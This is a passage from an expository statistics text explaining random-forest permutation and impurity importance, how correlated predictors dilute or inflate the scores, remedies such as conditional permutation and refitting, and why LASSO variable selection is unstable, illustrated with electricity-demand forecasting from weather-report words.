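The ideal model's error is just the noise, $\varepsilon$. Shuffling replaces $X_j$ with an unrelated value $X_j'$ from the same distribution, so the error becomes $\varepsilon + f_j(X_j) - f_j(X_j')$. The noise is uncorrelated with the rest, and the mean squared error therefore rises by the average of $(f_j(X_j) - f_j(X_j'))^2$. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, which gives

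$$I(X_j) = 2\,\text{Var}\left[f_j(X_j)\right]$$

In a linear model with coefficient $\alpha_j$, this is $2\alpha_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$. In the ice cream example, the coefficient was −0.47 and the variance of sales was 153, so shuffling the sales figures adds about 68 to a mean squared error of about 6. This raises the typical error from 2.5 to 8.6 GW.

The score has no sign because the formula squares the coefficient. It also depends on how much the predictor varies in the data. If demand falls by 1 GW per degree and temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees, temperature scores 72. In a sample of summer days with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, it scores 18, although each degree still has the same effect. The predictor's units don't affect the score. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient is smaller and the variance larger, and the two changes cancel.

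A strong influence that rarely occurs gets a low score. For a yes-or-no predictor that is "yes" on a fraction $p$ of days and changes demand by $a$, the formula becomes $2a^2p(1-p)$. Suppose demand falls by 6 GW at weekends and by 12 GW on two public holidays a year. The weekend predictor scores 14.7 and the holiday predictor scores 1.6, about a ninth as much, even though the holiday effect is twice as large. A grid operator planning for those two days would still need to account for the holiday effect.

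The same arithmetic affects the comparison of days and months in the weather reports. "Sunday" appears in about one report in seven and "august" in about one in twelve. If both words had the same effect on demand, "sunday" would score about 60% higher.

Gregorutti and colleagues found that scores from real forests, which are not ideal models, behaved much as expected from the formula. They averaged the scores of 1,000-tree forests over 100 simulated data sets with linear relationships. At the time, nobody had proved that the scores from Breiman's algorithm approach the formula's values as the data grow. Correlation between predictors also changes the contributions themselves.

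The formula also fails when predictors interact. In the earlier example of two coins, where the outcome is 1 only if exactly one lands heads, shuffling either coin makes a perfect model wrong half the time. Each coin therefore gets credit for all of the model's skill.

### Versions that can change the ranking

Some software divides permutation importance by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across trees divided by the square root of the number of trees. This favours predictors whose scores are consistent across trees. Suppose that, in a forest of 100 trees, one predictor averages 10 with a standard deviation of 50, and another averages 6 with a standard deviation of 10. Their standard errors are 5 and 1, so their scaled scores are 2 and 6, and the second predictor ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

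Growing 400 trees instead would double both scaled scores, though the predictors would be unchanged. Strobl and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the size of the scaled scores, which the standard R package, randomForest, reports by default. Scaling did slightly improve the ranking in their simulation, because it partly offset the erratic scores of predictors with many categories.

Other software divides every score by the total, as in the study of dengue deaths in Pune. The order stays the same, but readers can no longer tell how much any predictor affects the error. The shares are especially misleading when predictors interact. For example, each of the two coins would get 50%, though the model is useless if either coin is missing.

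Importance also depends on the error measure. Squared error gives extra weight to large mistakes, and so to rare predictors with large effects. For example, a model that otherwise makes no errors might use the two public holidays and a predictor that changes demand by 1 GW on half of all days. The holidays score 1.6 under squared error and 0.13 under absolute error, while the common predictor scores 0.5 under both, so the holidays rank higher only under squared error.

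Scikit-learn lets analysts choose the error measure for both kinds of importance. They can grow the trees to reduce squared or absolute error, which changes the impurity scores. They can also choose how `sklearn.inspection.permutation_importance` measures the model's accuracy when it shuffles a feature. A published ranking is hard to interpret unless the forecaster reports these settings.

### Which importance did the electricity study plot?

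Obst and colleagues describe importance as the increase in error on out-of-bag samples, which is permutation importance, and introduce their chart of the top twenty words as importance "in the RF OOB sense". But they grew their forests with scikit-learn, whose forests have only one built-in importance score, `feature_importances_`, which is impurity importance. The library uses out-of-bag observations only to make forecasts and measure overall accuracy.

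This is an easy mistake to make. An older version of scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestRegressor* described the built-in scores only as "the feature importances", without naming the measure. Niyaghi (2018), whose mailing-list question Louppe was answering, had noticed that Breiman's definition used out-of-bag cases and scikit-learn's did not, and asked whether the rankings could differ much.

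Two other details suggest that the study used impurity importance. The team call the scores in their chart "normalized", and a copy of slightly later scikit-learn documentation, kept with an OCaml package, describes the built-in score as a "(normalized) total reduction of the criterion". Scikit-learn also had no built-in permutation function when the study appeared in October 2019. The scikit-learn Consortium lists that function as new in version 0.22, released on 3 December that year.

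However, the team could have computed permutation importance another way. In the same mailing-list discussion, Sebastian (2018) offered a function that shuffles predictors for any scikit-learn model, although it uses a separate validation set instead of out-of-bag observations. The team could also have written a few lines of code to do exactly what they describe. Either way, they could have normalised the scores. The study's text alone is not enough to determine which measure they plotted.

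If the chart plots permutation importance, it shows that shuffling the scores for "august" across left-out days increases the forest's errors on those days. If it plots impurity importance, it shows only that splits on "august" reduced the error on the days used to grow the trees. The names of months and weekend days would probably rank high on both measures because they are strongly linked with demand. The order of the weaker words is less certain, because impurity importance would favour common words with many different scores.

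The shorter list of 52 words forecast well, so not knowing which score produced it doesn't undermine the selection. The reports and demand figures are public, so another researcher could compute both rankings and check which one matches the published chart.

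## What happens to forest importance when predictors are correlated?

Most predictors in a forecasting model are correlated with others. Yesterday's temperature is close to today's, and a weather report that mentions snow probably also mentions freezing and is dated in a winter month. This correlation can lower a predictor's permutation importance, because other predictors carry much of the same information. It can also raise the predictor's importance, because shuffling one predictor by itself creates days with combinations of values that could never occur.

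### Dilution

Suppose several winter words are equally useful for forecasting demand and equally correlated with one another. Gregorutti and colleagues worked out how each word would score in the ideal model described earlier. If the words and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, and each word's scores have a variance of 1, its permutation importance is

$$I = 2\left(\frac{t}{1-c+pc}\right)^2$$

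where $p$ is the number of words, $c$ is the correlation between any two of them, and $t$ is the covariance of each word with demand. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It equals their correlation when both have a variance of 1.)

If $t$ is 0.7, a single word scores 0.98, but each of five words with a correlation of 0.8 between them scores about 0.056. The last column of the table gives the score from shuffling all the words as a block, so that each day's values move together to another day.

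| Number of words | Score of each word | Sum of the scores | Score when shuffled as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

The fraction in the brackets is the coefficient that the ideal model gives each word. A single word gets 0.7, and each of the five gets about 0.17. Shuffling one of the five leaves the other four in place, so the forecast hardly changes. The score depends on the square of the coefficient, so it shrinks faster than the coefficient, and even the sum of the five scores is far below the single word's 0.98. Yet the five words together account for 58% of the variance in demand, compared with 49% for the single word.

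When Gregorutti and colleagues simulated between 2 and 62 predictors with a correlation of 0.5, the average importance scores from their forests closely followed the formula.

A predictor's rank therefore depends on what else the analyst put in the model. If "snow" ranks first and the analyst adds four near-synonyms, it may fall below a weaker word that has no synonyms. Impurity importance has a similar problem. Two identical columns give a tree identical splits, so on average each gets half the credit.

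Negative correlation raises the scores instead. If two predictors each have a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome, each scores 0.5 when they are uncorrelated and 1.39 when their correlation is −0.4. "January" and "february" are a mild example, since both go with high demand but a report normally has only one of them. If we treat each word as present or absent, their correlation is about −0.09, which would raise both scores by about a fifth in a model with no other words.

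### Ranking once or ranking repeatedly

Dilution matters when analysts use importance to shorten a list of predictors. In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two predictors have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent predictors have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome, and some others are useless. The formula gives the two best predictors an importance of 0.27 each and the four independent ones 0.72 each. An analyst who ranks the predictors once and adds them from the top would add all four independent predictors before either of the best two.

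Recursive elimination avoids this. The analyst grows a forest, scores the predictors, removes the lowest-ranked one, and then grows a new forest and scores the rest again. Once one of the correlated pair is removed, importance is no longer split between the two, so the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first.

Recursive elimination can perform much better than a single ranking on real data. Gregorutti and colleagues classified the soil in satellite images using the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels in four colour bands, which makes 36 highly correlated predictors. The forest misclassified 48% of the out-of-bag observations with five predictors chosen from a single ranking, compared with 13% with five chosen by recursive elimination. The top ten predictors in the single ranking included none from one of the four bands.

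The team behind the electricity study ranked the words once and chose 52 from that ranking. This probably did little harm to the forecasts, since the forest with 52 words was about as accurate as the one with the full vocabulary. In simulations by Gregorutti and colleagues, the two methods also gave similar errors when each could keep as many predictors as it needed, and differed mainly when the lists were very short. But a word's absence from the 52 is poor evidence that it carries little information about demand, because the forest may have divided the importance among that word and several correlated ones.

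Recursive elimination needs a new forest for every predictor removed, and it tends to keep useless predictors. Velthoen, Cai and Jongbloed (2020), in *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection*, tested the procedure on simulated data with 25 predictors, only three of which mattered. It kept many of the others, and kept more of them as the sample grew. A forest can predict almost as well with a useless predictor as without it, so removing one hardly changes the out-of-bag error that determines where the procedure stops.

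Velthoen and colleagues instead start with no predictors and add one at a time, stopping when a statistical test shows no further improvement. When they used this method to correct forecasts of maximum temperature in the Netherlands, it selected fewer than a tenth of the 71 available predictors and was about as accurate as a forest with all of them. In simulations, it did better than recursive elimination when predictors affected both the average outcome and how much the outcome varied. But when they affected only the average and the sample was small, it missed more of the useful predictors. It would also be slow for text, because choosing just the first word from a French vocabulary of 3,312 would require fitting 3,312 forests.

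### Inflation

In a hypothetical country, half the days are cold and snowy, with a demand of 70 GW, and half are warm and dry, with a demand of 45 GW. Demand depends only on temperature. A tree can separate the two kinds of day perfectly by splitting on either temperature or snow, so about half the trees in a forest will use each.

Shuffling the snow column gives half the days the wrong value. Some warm days now have snow, and the trees that split on snow forecast 70 GW for them instead of 45. The mean squared error of these trees rises by 312.5. The trees that split on temperature are unaffected, so snow's score for the whole forest is about 156, although snow has no effect on demand. Temperature gets the same score, half of what it would get in a model that used the true rule.

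Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute the problem to extrapolation. The forest must forecast for combinations of values unlike any in its training data, and the data don't determine what those forecasts should be. In one of their simulations, the outcome equals $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there are data, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on $x_1$. But when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which almost never happens in the data, some trees average training points where both are high and others average points where both are low. Predictions in these nearly empty regions therefore depend on both variables, and shuffling moves many observations there.

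Real forests also favour correlated predictors while the trees are growing. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve predictors. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and five zeros. When several predictors were available for the first split, the trees used the third and fourth more often than the fifth and sixth, whose coefficients were much larger in absolute value.

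The correlated predictors received permutation scores far higher than their coefficients would justify. The problem was worst when the trees had the fewest predictors to choose from at each split, because a correlated predictor could be chosen at the top of a tree whenever the stronger predictors were not among the candidates.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the simulation with 2,000 observations and showed why the fourth predictor did so well. Its coefficient is zero, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.79 because it is correlated with three predictors that affect the outcome. The fifth predictor has a coefficient of −5 but a correlation with the outcome of only −0.36. A tree's first split considers each predictor by itself, so the fourth looks like a better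 choice than the fifth.

Correlation among the predictors wasn't enough to create importance from nothing. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all twelve coefficients to zero, the raw scores of the correlated predictors were higher than the others by a negligible 0.014. (The scaled scores, which divide by the standard error, were clearly biased even then.)

They also doubt that "bias" is always the right word. The forest does use the fourth predictor, so a high score describes the forest fairly, even if it is a bad guide to the equation that produced the data. In a genetic study, a marker may score highly only because it is close to the gene that matters, and its high score can help researchers find that gene.

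The inflation can reverse a ranking. Hooker and Mentch ran another simulation with ten predictors whose coefficients were known. The first two had a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Forests and neural networks ranked these two above three independent predictors with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear model ranked them correctly. In a variant of this simulation, more data removed the inflation when the correlation was low, but at high correlations some remained even with 5,000 observations.

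Forests are at least protected from the most extreme results, because each tree's forecast is an average of training outcomes and can never fall outside their range, however unusual the inputs. A regression with interaction terms has no such limit. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted one to house values in Boston. Shuffling a zoning variable raised its mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72. The forest they fitted to the same data was much less affected.

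### How scores can both fall and rise

The dilution and inflation results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed as the correlation between predictors rises. The dilution formula fixes each predictor's covariance with the outcome, so the coefficients have to shrink. In the simulations that show inflation, the coefficients stay fixed and the covariances grow.

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and both predictors have a variance of 1. If they are uncorrelated, each has a covariance of 1 with the outcome, and the formula gives a score of $2(1/1)^2 = 2$. If their correlation is 0.9, each has a covariance of 1.9, and the formula gives $2(1.9/1.9)^2 = 2$. So correlation doesn't change the true regression function's score as long as the coefficients stay the same. Inflation is the amount by which a fitted forest's score exceeds the true function's score.

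Borgonovo and colleagues measured this with Hooker and Mentch's ten-predictor simulation. With no correlation, the true score of each of the first two predictors is 0.167. When they raised the correlation to 0.9, the scores from a linear model and a neural network stayed close to that value, but the forest's scores rose. The forest was also the least accurate of the three, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on new data compared with about 0.99 for the others.

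The reported "ground truth", which fell from 0.167 to 0.033, is a conditional importance, which measures what $x_1$ adds once the other predictors, including $x_2$, are known. Under ordinary shuffling, a model that had learned the equation perfectly would still score 0.167. The forest's error looks enormous when measured against 0.033, but the gap between 0.033 and 0.167 comes from the choice of definition, and only the rise above 0.167 comes from the forest.

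Readers of a published chart usually can't tell these effects apart. "Snow" might rank low because the forest splits importance between it and "freezing", or high because the forest makes odd forecasts for snowy days in August.

### Shuffling among similar days

One remedy is to shuffle a predictor only among observations that are alike in other respects, so that snow moves from one cold day to another but never to a heatwave. The method of Strobl and colleagues, conditional permutation, works on one tree at a time:

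1. The analyst chooses the predictors to hold roughly constant, for example all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the predictor of interest.
2. The computer collects every value at which the tree splits on those predictors and uses these values to divide the out-of-bag observations into cells.
3. It shuffles the predictor of interest within each cell and records how much the tree's error rises.
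4. It averages the result over all the trees.

In the simulation with twelve predictors, this approach gave the first two predictors about the same importance as the two independent ones with coefficients of the same size. It reduced the scores of the third and fourth predictors but left them too high. In real data on 310 short protein fragments, it moved one chemical property from eleventh place to seventh, ahead of two others that had ranked higher mainly because of their correlation with influential predictors.

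The method needs useful splits to condition on. In the imaginary snowy country, a tree that splits on snow never splits on temperature, so there are no cells within which to shuffle snow, and its unwarranted score remains. With many correlated predictors, the cells must also be large enough to contain enough observations to shuffle, but Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that large cells still allow a good deal of extrapolation.

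The conditional method is also so slow that Nicodemus and colleagues could compute its scores for only 500 of their 2,000 observations. In their larger trees, it sometimes overcorrected, ranking the independent predictors above correlated ones with coefficients of the same size.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) describes a version that works with any model. It predicts the predictor of interest from all the others, shuffles the errors of those predictions, and adds them back to the predictions. For temperature, this would keep the part that the season and the other predictors explain, and shuffle only how much warmer or colder the day was than predicted. In the paper's simulations, ordinary shuffling identified more useless predictors as important when the correlation rose, but the conditional version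 did not. Both methods ranked the predictors about equally well.

This version needs an additional model for each predictor, or 1,202 models for the British weather words. The reconstructed values can also be impossible, such as a negative score for a word. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by shuffling on a transformed scale that keeps every value within its original range. Their proof that the new data match the original distribution assumes that the predictors are jointly normal after the transformation, which is implausible for columns that are nearly all zeros.

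### Leaving a predictor out

An analyst can avoid impossible days altogether by removing a predictor, refitting the forest and measuring how much the error rises. Hooker and Mentch also recommend a variant that shuffles the predictor's values before refitting instead of removing it, so that both forests have the same number of predictors. In their simulations, refitting and conditional permutation ranked the predictors in the same order.

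For a linear model, they show that the increase in squared error from dropping a predictor is approximately

$$\beta_j^2 \times \text{Var}(X_j \text{ given the other predictors})$$

and conditional permutation gives twice as much. In the earlier ice cream example, temperature alone determines demand apart from random variation, and ordinary shuffling gives it a score of 72. But anyone who knows the ice cream sales can estimate the temperature quite well, leaving a variance of only about 2.1 instead of 36. Dropping temperature and refitting therefore adds about 2.1 to the squared error. This is the right figure for a manager who is deciding whether to keep paying for temperature data, and a very misleading one for anybody who wants to know what drives demand.

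Hooker and Mentch forecast hourly bicycle rentals from 14 predictors. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after they refitted the model. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose predictors might have kept temperature instead of the year, which ranked higher after refitting.

Refitting the forest takes a lot of computing time. Scoring every British weather word once would take 1,202 new forests, and several times as many if the analyst repeats each fit to average out the randomness. The scores also describe a different forest from the published one, so they are little help to an engineer investigating a strange forecast.

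### Shuffling whole groups

Shuffling correlated predictors as a block largely removes dilution. In the table above, five winter words score 0.056 each but 1.17 together, and the block's score barely changes as the number of words grows.

A block's score can't be calculated from its members' scores. In a linear model, two predictors with a variance of 1 and coefficients of 1 score 2 each when shuffled separately, whatever their correlation. When shuffled together, they score 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9 but only 0.4 if it is −0.9, because their effects then nearly cancel out. Hooker and Mentch consider the most reliable check they know of for shared importance to be removing or shuffling pairs of predictors together and then refitting the model.

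But the analyst has to choose the groups, and the result doesn't show which member of a group matters. With a bad choice, the forest can also still have to extrapolate. If an analyst shuffled all the month names in the weather reports as a block, some reports would still combine "august" with "snow". Putting the seasonal weather words in the same block as the months would prevent this, but the score would then measure the importance of everything seasonal. The data may not support anything more specific, since few reports contain both "august" and "snow".

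### Measuring small changes

Zhu and Apley base their importance measure on accumulated local effects, which measure how the forecast responds to small, realistic changes in a predictor. This requires neither shuffling nor refitting. To score temperature, the computer divides its range into intervals that contain about the same number of days. For each day between, say, 2 and 4 degrees, it makes one forecast with the temperature set to 2 and another with it set to 4, leaving the other predictors unchanged. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the coldest interval to the warmest, which gives a curve of forecast against temperature. The importance of temperature is the variance of that curve across the days in the data.

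Each day's temperature is changed only slightly, so the forest never has to make a forecast for an unrealistic combination such as a heatwave with snow. If the model is a sum of separate contributions from each predictor, a predictor's score equals the variance of its own contribution, and the method itself doesn't dilute it. A second version tracks individual days instead of averages to include interactions between predictors. Both versions use only the fitted model and are much faster than the usual alternatives.

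The method works best for measurements such as temperature. A word has a score of zero in most reports, so the smallest step is often the whole difference between leaving the word out and mentioning it. Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance measures from accumulated local effects. One was sensitive to the choice of intervals and ranked the predictors badly in the ten-predictor simulation. The other gave the two correlated predictors the same importance as independent ones with equal coefficients, as Zhu and Apley would want.

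### Testing for extrapolation

Since all these remedies take extra work, Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose checking first whether ordinary shuffling has made the forest extrapolate. Before growing the forest, the analyst adds a column of random numbers. After shuffling a predictor, the analyst measures how far each altered observation is from the training observations that end up in the same final groups of the trees, then repeats the measurement after shuffling the random column instead. If shuffling the real predictor produces clearly larger distances, the forest is extrapolating and the predictor's importance score is suspect.

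In a simulation with two correlated predictors and six independent ones, the test gave the correlated pair p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the typical value for the others was above 0.5. (A small p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.) The test also worked in a case that a table of correlations would have missed, where two predictors had zero correlation but depended on each other completely, like the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle.

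Foote and Krizanc judge the test by whether it flags predictors whose ordinary score is much higher than their conditional score. This standard is too generous because the two scores differ even without extrapolation. In their first simulation, the correlated predictors have coefficients of 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.75. With a perfect model, each would have an ordinary score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875. So the test detects unrealistic data, but we can't use it to measure how much of a gap between the scores the forest causes.

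It also fails when there are many predictors, because all the distances become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 observations, the problem appeared with well under 250 predictors, and larger samples helped only slightly. The authors suggest first combining the predictors into a few summary variables. For a vocabulary of 1,202 words, that would mean giving up the ranking of individual words, which was the purpose of the chart.

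### Should a near-duplicate score zero?

Suppose a model uses two thermometers a few metres apart. Conditional permutation and refitting would both give each a score close to zero, since either can replace the other. Researchers disagree about whether this is a useful result or a serious fault.

Zhu and Apley consider it a fault. Suppose the two thermometers have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a third, independent predictor has a coefficient of 0.2, with all three on a common scale. Conditional importance is then proportional to 0.02 for each thermometer and 0.04 for the third predictor, so the predictor with the weakest influence on the forecast ranks first. Zhu and Apley add that this would be especially misleading if someone could later change the correlated predictors separately, because the model would then respond strongly to each.

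Strobl and colleagues consider the same behaviour an advantage. In one study they cite, hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths, but the association disappeared once the researchers took account of how ill the patients were. A conditional score of zero would reflect that complication rates added no further information about mortality. Chamma and colleagues take the same view for cases where a clinic is deciding which tests it needs.

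Both sides are right about their own examples, and the choice of score should depend on the decision being made. The owner of the two thermometers can safely sell one, as the conditional score suggests. Selling both because both scored zero would be a serious mistake, and only a score for the pair would reveal it. If the owner is worried that one thermometer might break and send random readings, ordinary shuffling is the best guide, because a broken thermometer also produces combinations of readings that two working ones never would.

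To test whether "snow" in the weather reports adds information that "january" does not, a forecaster should remove "snow", refit the forest and see whether the forecasts get worse. To test whether the forest relies on winter vocabulary as a whole, the forecaster should shuffle those words together. The published ranking can't settle either question because it scores one word at a time.

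## Why does LASSO keep one predictor and drop another?

When several predictors carry much the same information, a random forest divides the importance among them, while the LASSO usually keeps one or two and gives the rest a coefficient of exactly zero. The LASSO can keep a predictor that has no effect on the outcome and drop one that has a large effect, so its selection is not a reliable guide to which predictors matter.

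### The threshold for entry

Suppose a LASSO's forecasts leave an error of $r_t$ on day $t$ (the residual), and predictor $j$ has a coefficient of zero. Raising that coefficient by a tiny amount $\delta$ lowers the sum of squared errors by about $2\delta\sum_t x_{tj}r_t$ and adds $\lambda\delta$ to the penalty. The change is worth making only if the saving is larger than the extra penalty. With $N$ observations and predictors that have a mean of zero, the LASSO's coefficients must therefore satisfy

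$$|\text{Cov}(x_j, r)| \le \frac{\lambda}{2N} \;\text{ if } \beta_j = 0, \qquad \text{Cov}(x_j, r) = \frac{\lambda}{2N}\,\text{sign}(\beta_j) \;\text{ if } \beta_j \ne 0$$

This is the optimality condition. A predictor's coefficient stays at zero as long as its covariance with the residual is below the threshold $\lambda/2N$. The residual is what the other predictors leave unexplained, so whether a predictor is selected depends on which others are already in the model.

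Suppose a model predicts demand from scores for two weather words, "snow" and "freezing", with all three variables scaled to a variance of 1. "Snow" has a covariance of 0.7 with demand, "freezing" has 0.6, and the two words have a correlation of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.3, "snow" gets a coefficient of 0.4, which reduces its covariance with the residual to 0.3. That coefficient also reduces the covariance of "freezing" with the residual to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.28, just below the threshold, so "freezing" gets a coefficient of zero. If "freezing" were the only predictor, its coefficient would be 0.3. With both words in the model, its coefficient is nonzero only when the threshold is below 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.56 for "snow" and 0.06 for "freezing".

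If a few unusual days had given "freezing" the covariance of 0.7 and "snow" 0.6, the LASSO would have kept "freezing" and dropped "snow".

When two predictors are identical, the data don't determine which one LASSO keeps. Suppose the "snow" column appears twice. The forecast depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, and so does the penalty if they have the same sign. Coefficients of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.3 all give the same forecasts and the same penalty. (Coefficients of 0.6 and −0.2 would also give the same forecasts, but the penalty would be twice as large.) The result therefore depends on the algorithm. A common one starts with every coefficient at zero and updates them one at a time, so whichever column comes first in the file gets the whole 0.4.

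### An irrelevant predictor that enters first

The LASSO can choose wrongly even with unlimited data. Suppose demand is the sum of cold, wind and noise, where cold and wind are independent and each have variance 1. Weather writers use the word "bitter" for days that are cold, windy or both, so suppose the word's score, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The score adds no information about demand once we know cold and wind.

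Cold and wind each have a covariance of 1 with demand, but "bitter" has a covariance of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. As the analyst lowers the threshold from a high value, "bitter" is the first predictor to enter:

| Threshold | Cold | Wind | "Bitter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

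No positive penalty selects the right set of predictors. At thresholds between 0.7 and 1.2, the model contains only the irrelevant word, "bitter". Below 0.7 it contains all three predictors, and "bitter" drops out only when the penalty is zero, which makes the LASSO ordinary least squares.

LASSO keeps "bitter" because it can partly replace cold and wind while reducing the total size of the coefficients. Giving "bitter" a coefficient of $b$ allows the coefficients of cold and wind to shrink by $0.6b$ each, so the total falls by $1.2b - b = 0.2b$. The substitution makes the forecasts slightly worse, but for small $b$ the harm is proportional to $b^2$, so a small enough substitution always lowers the sum of error and penalty that LASSO minimizes.

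Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the general rule, which they call the irrepresentable condition:

$$\left|C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\right| < 1$$

Here $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the relevant predictors, $C_{21}$ contains the correlations between the irrelevant and relevant predictors, and $\text{sign}(\beta_{(1)})$ lists the signs of the relevant predictors' true coefficients. To check the condition, we regress each irrelevant predictor on all the relevant ones, reverse the sign of the fitted coefficient for any relevant predictor that lowers the outcome, and add up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant predictor. For "bitter" it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If wind lowered demand instead of raising it, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold.

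For a fixed number of predictors, Zhao and Yu proved that the LASSO can be relied on to find the right predictors with the right signs as the data grow if and only if the condition holds, apart from borderline cases. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the condition is sufficient when the number of predictors grows with the data.

They tested how much the condition matters in samples of ordinary size by simulating 100 sets of correlated predictors, each with 100 observations and 32 predictors, five of them relevant. The condition failed in 67 sets. They then generated outcomes for each set 1,000 times and checked whether the LASSO selected the right predictors with the right signs at any penalty. Such a penalty nearly always existed when the total was below 0.8, and hardly ever when it was above 1.3.

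The condition is hard to meet with many predictors. Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it when all the true coefficients were positive. With eight predictors, one of them relevant, all the matrices satisfied it. With 32 predictors, 83% did when four were relevant and 1.3% did when 16 were. With 256 predictors, 19.5% did when 32 were relevant and none did when 64 were. Real predictors don't have random correlations, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

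### Ten samples of houses

Mullainathan and Spiess (*Machine Learning*, Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2017) tested how much the variables a LASSO selects depend on the sample. They used 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey and predicted each home's log value from 150 variables and 12 indicators for missing answers. They fitted the LASSO to a random tenth of the homes and chose the penalty that minimised the error on the rest. Then they randomly divided all the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a LASSO with that penalty to each group.

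Each of the ten models left out more than half the variables, but they left out different ones, and few variables were consistently used or left out. The models' $R^2$ was roughly the same in every group. Because the penalty was fixed and the groups were random, only chance differences between samples of homes could have changed the selection. Mullainathan and Spiess explain that correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, can substitute for each other, so very different sets of variables can give similar predictions. The LASSO in their main analysis didn't use the number of dining rooms, but they warn against concluding that dining rooms don't affect prices.

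The British weather model is probably no more stable, because it had far fewer observations for each candidate predictor, and many of its reports came from consecutive days with similar weather. Obst and colleagues show one fitted LASSO, so readers can't tell which words LASSO would keep in another sample of days.

### Why a penalty chosen for forecasting lets in too much

Choosing the penalty by the model's error on held-back data is sensible for forecasting, but it tends to keep irrelevant predictors even when the predictors are uncorrelated.

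Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated predictors on a common scale. Ten have a true coefficient of 1 and the other 90 have a true coefficient of zero. Least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1, so the 90 irrelevant predictors get small nonzero coefficients. The LASSO then moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed threshold, and any estimate smaller than the threshold becomes exactly zero. A higher threshold removes more of the irrelevant predictors, but it also shrinks the ten real coefficients more, which makes the forecasts worse.

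| Threshold | Irrelevant predictors kept, on average | Squared error added by wrong coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 90 | 1.00 |
| 0.114 (best forecasts) | 23 | 0.33 |
| 0.254 | 1 | 0.75 |

The threshold that gives the best forecasts keeps all ten relevant predictors and about 23 irrelevant ones. Keeping only one irrelevant predictor would more than double the avoidable error. The 23 irrelevant predictors have small coefficients, so they do little damage to the forecasts and are hard to detect from the forecast errors.

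Some analysts use a "one standard error rule", which Mullainathan and Spiess describe but did not use. It picks the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest, rather than the model with the lowest error. This usually leaves fewer predictors, but it can't remove one like "bitter", which stays in the model at every penalty that keeps cold and wind.

### What a zero means

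A zero coefficient means that the predictor's covariance with the residual was too small to exceed the penalty. Sometimes this is because another predictor already accounts for the same variation, as with "snow" and "freezing". It can also happen when a predictor has a real effect that is too small or too rare.

In an earlier example, demand fell by 6 GW at weekends and by 12 GW on two public holidays a year. After the analyst standardises the predictors, the weekend coefficient is 2.7 GW per standard deviation and the holiday coefficient is only 0.9, because the holiday column hardly varies. If we treat the two predictors as uncorrelated, LASSO with a threshold of 1 GW keeps the weekend predictor and drops the holiday one.

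In finance the threshold can be very high. Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2017), in *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, forecast individual share returns one minute ahead from the previous three minutes of returns on all New York Stock Exchange stocks. This gave them about 6,000 candidate predictors and only 30 minutes of data for each fit. On average, the LASSO used the returns of about 13 other stocks, and adding its forecasts to a standard model improved accuracy on new data. But the average penalty excluded anything weaker than 2.5% a month, about twice the strength of well-known predictors of weekly and monthly returns, so a real predictor of ordinary strength would have had a coefficient of zero.

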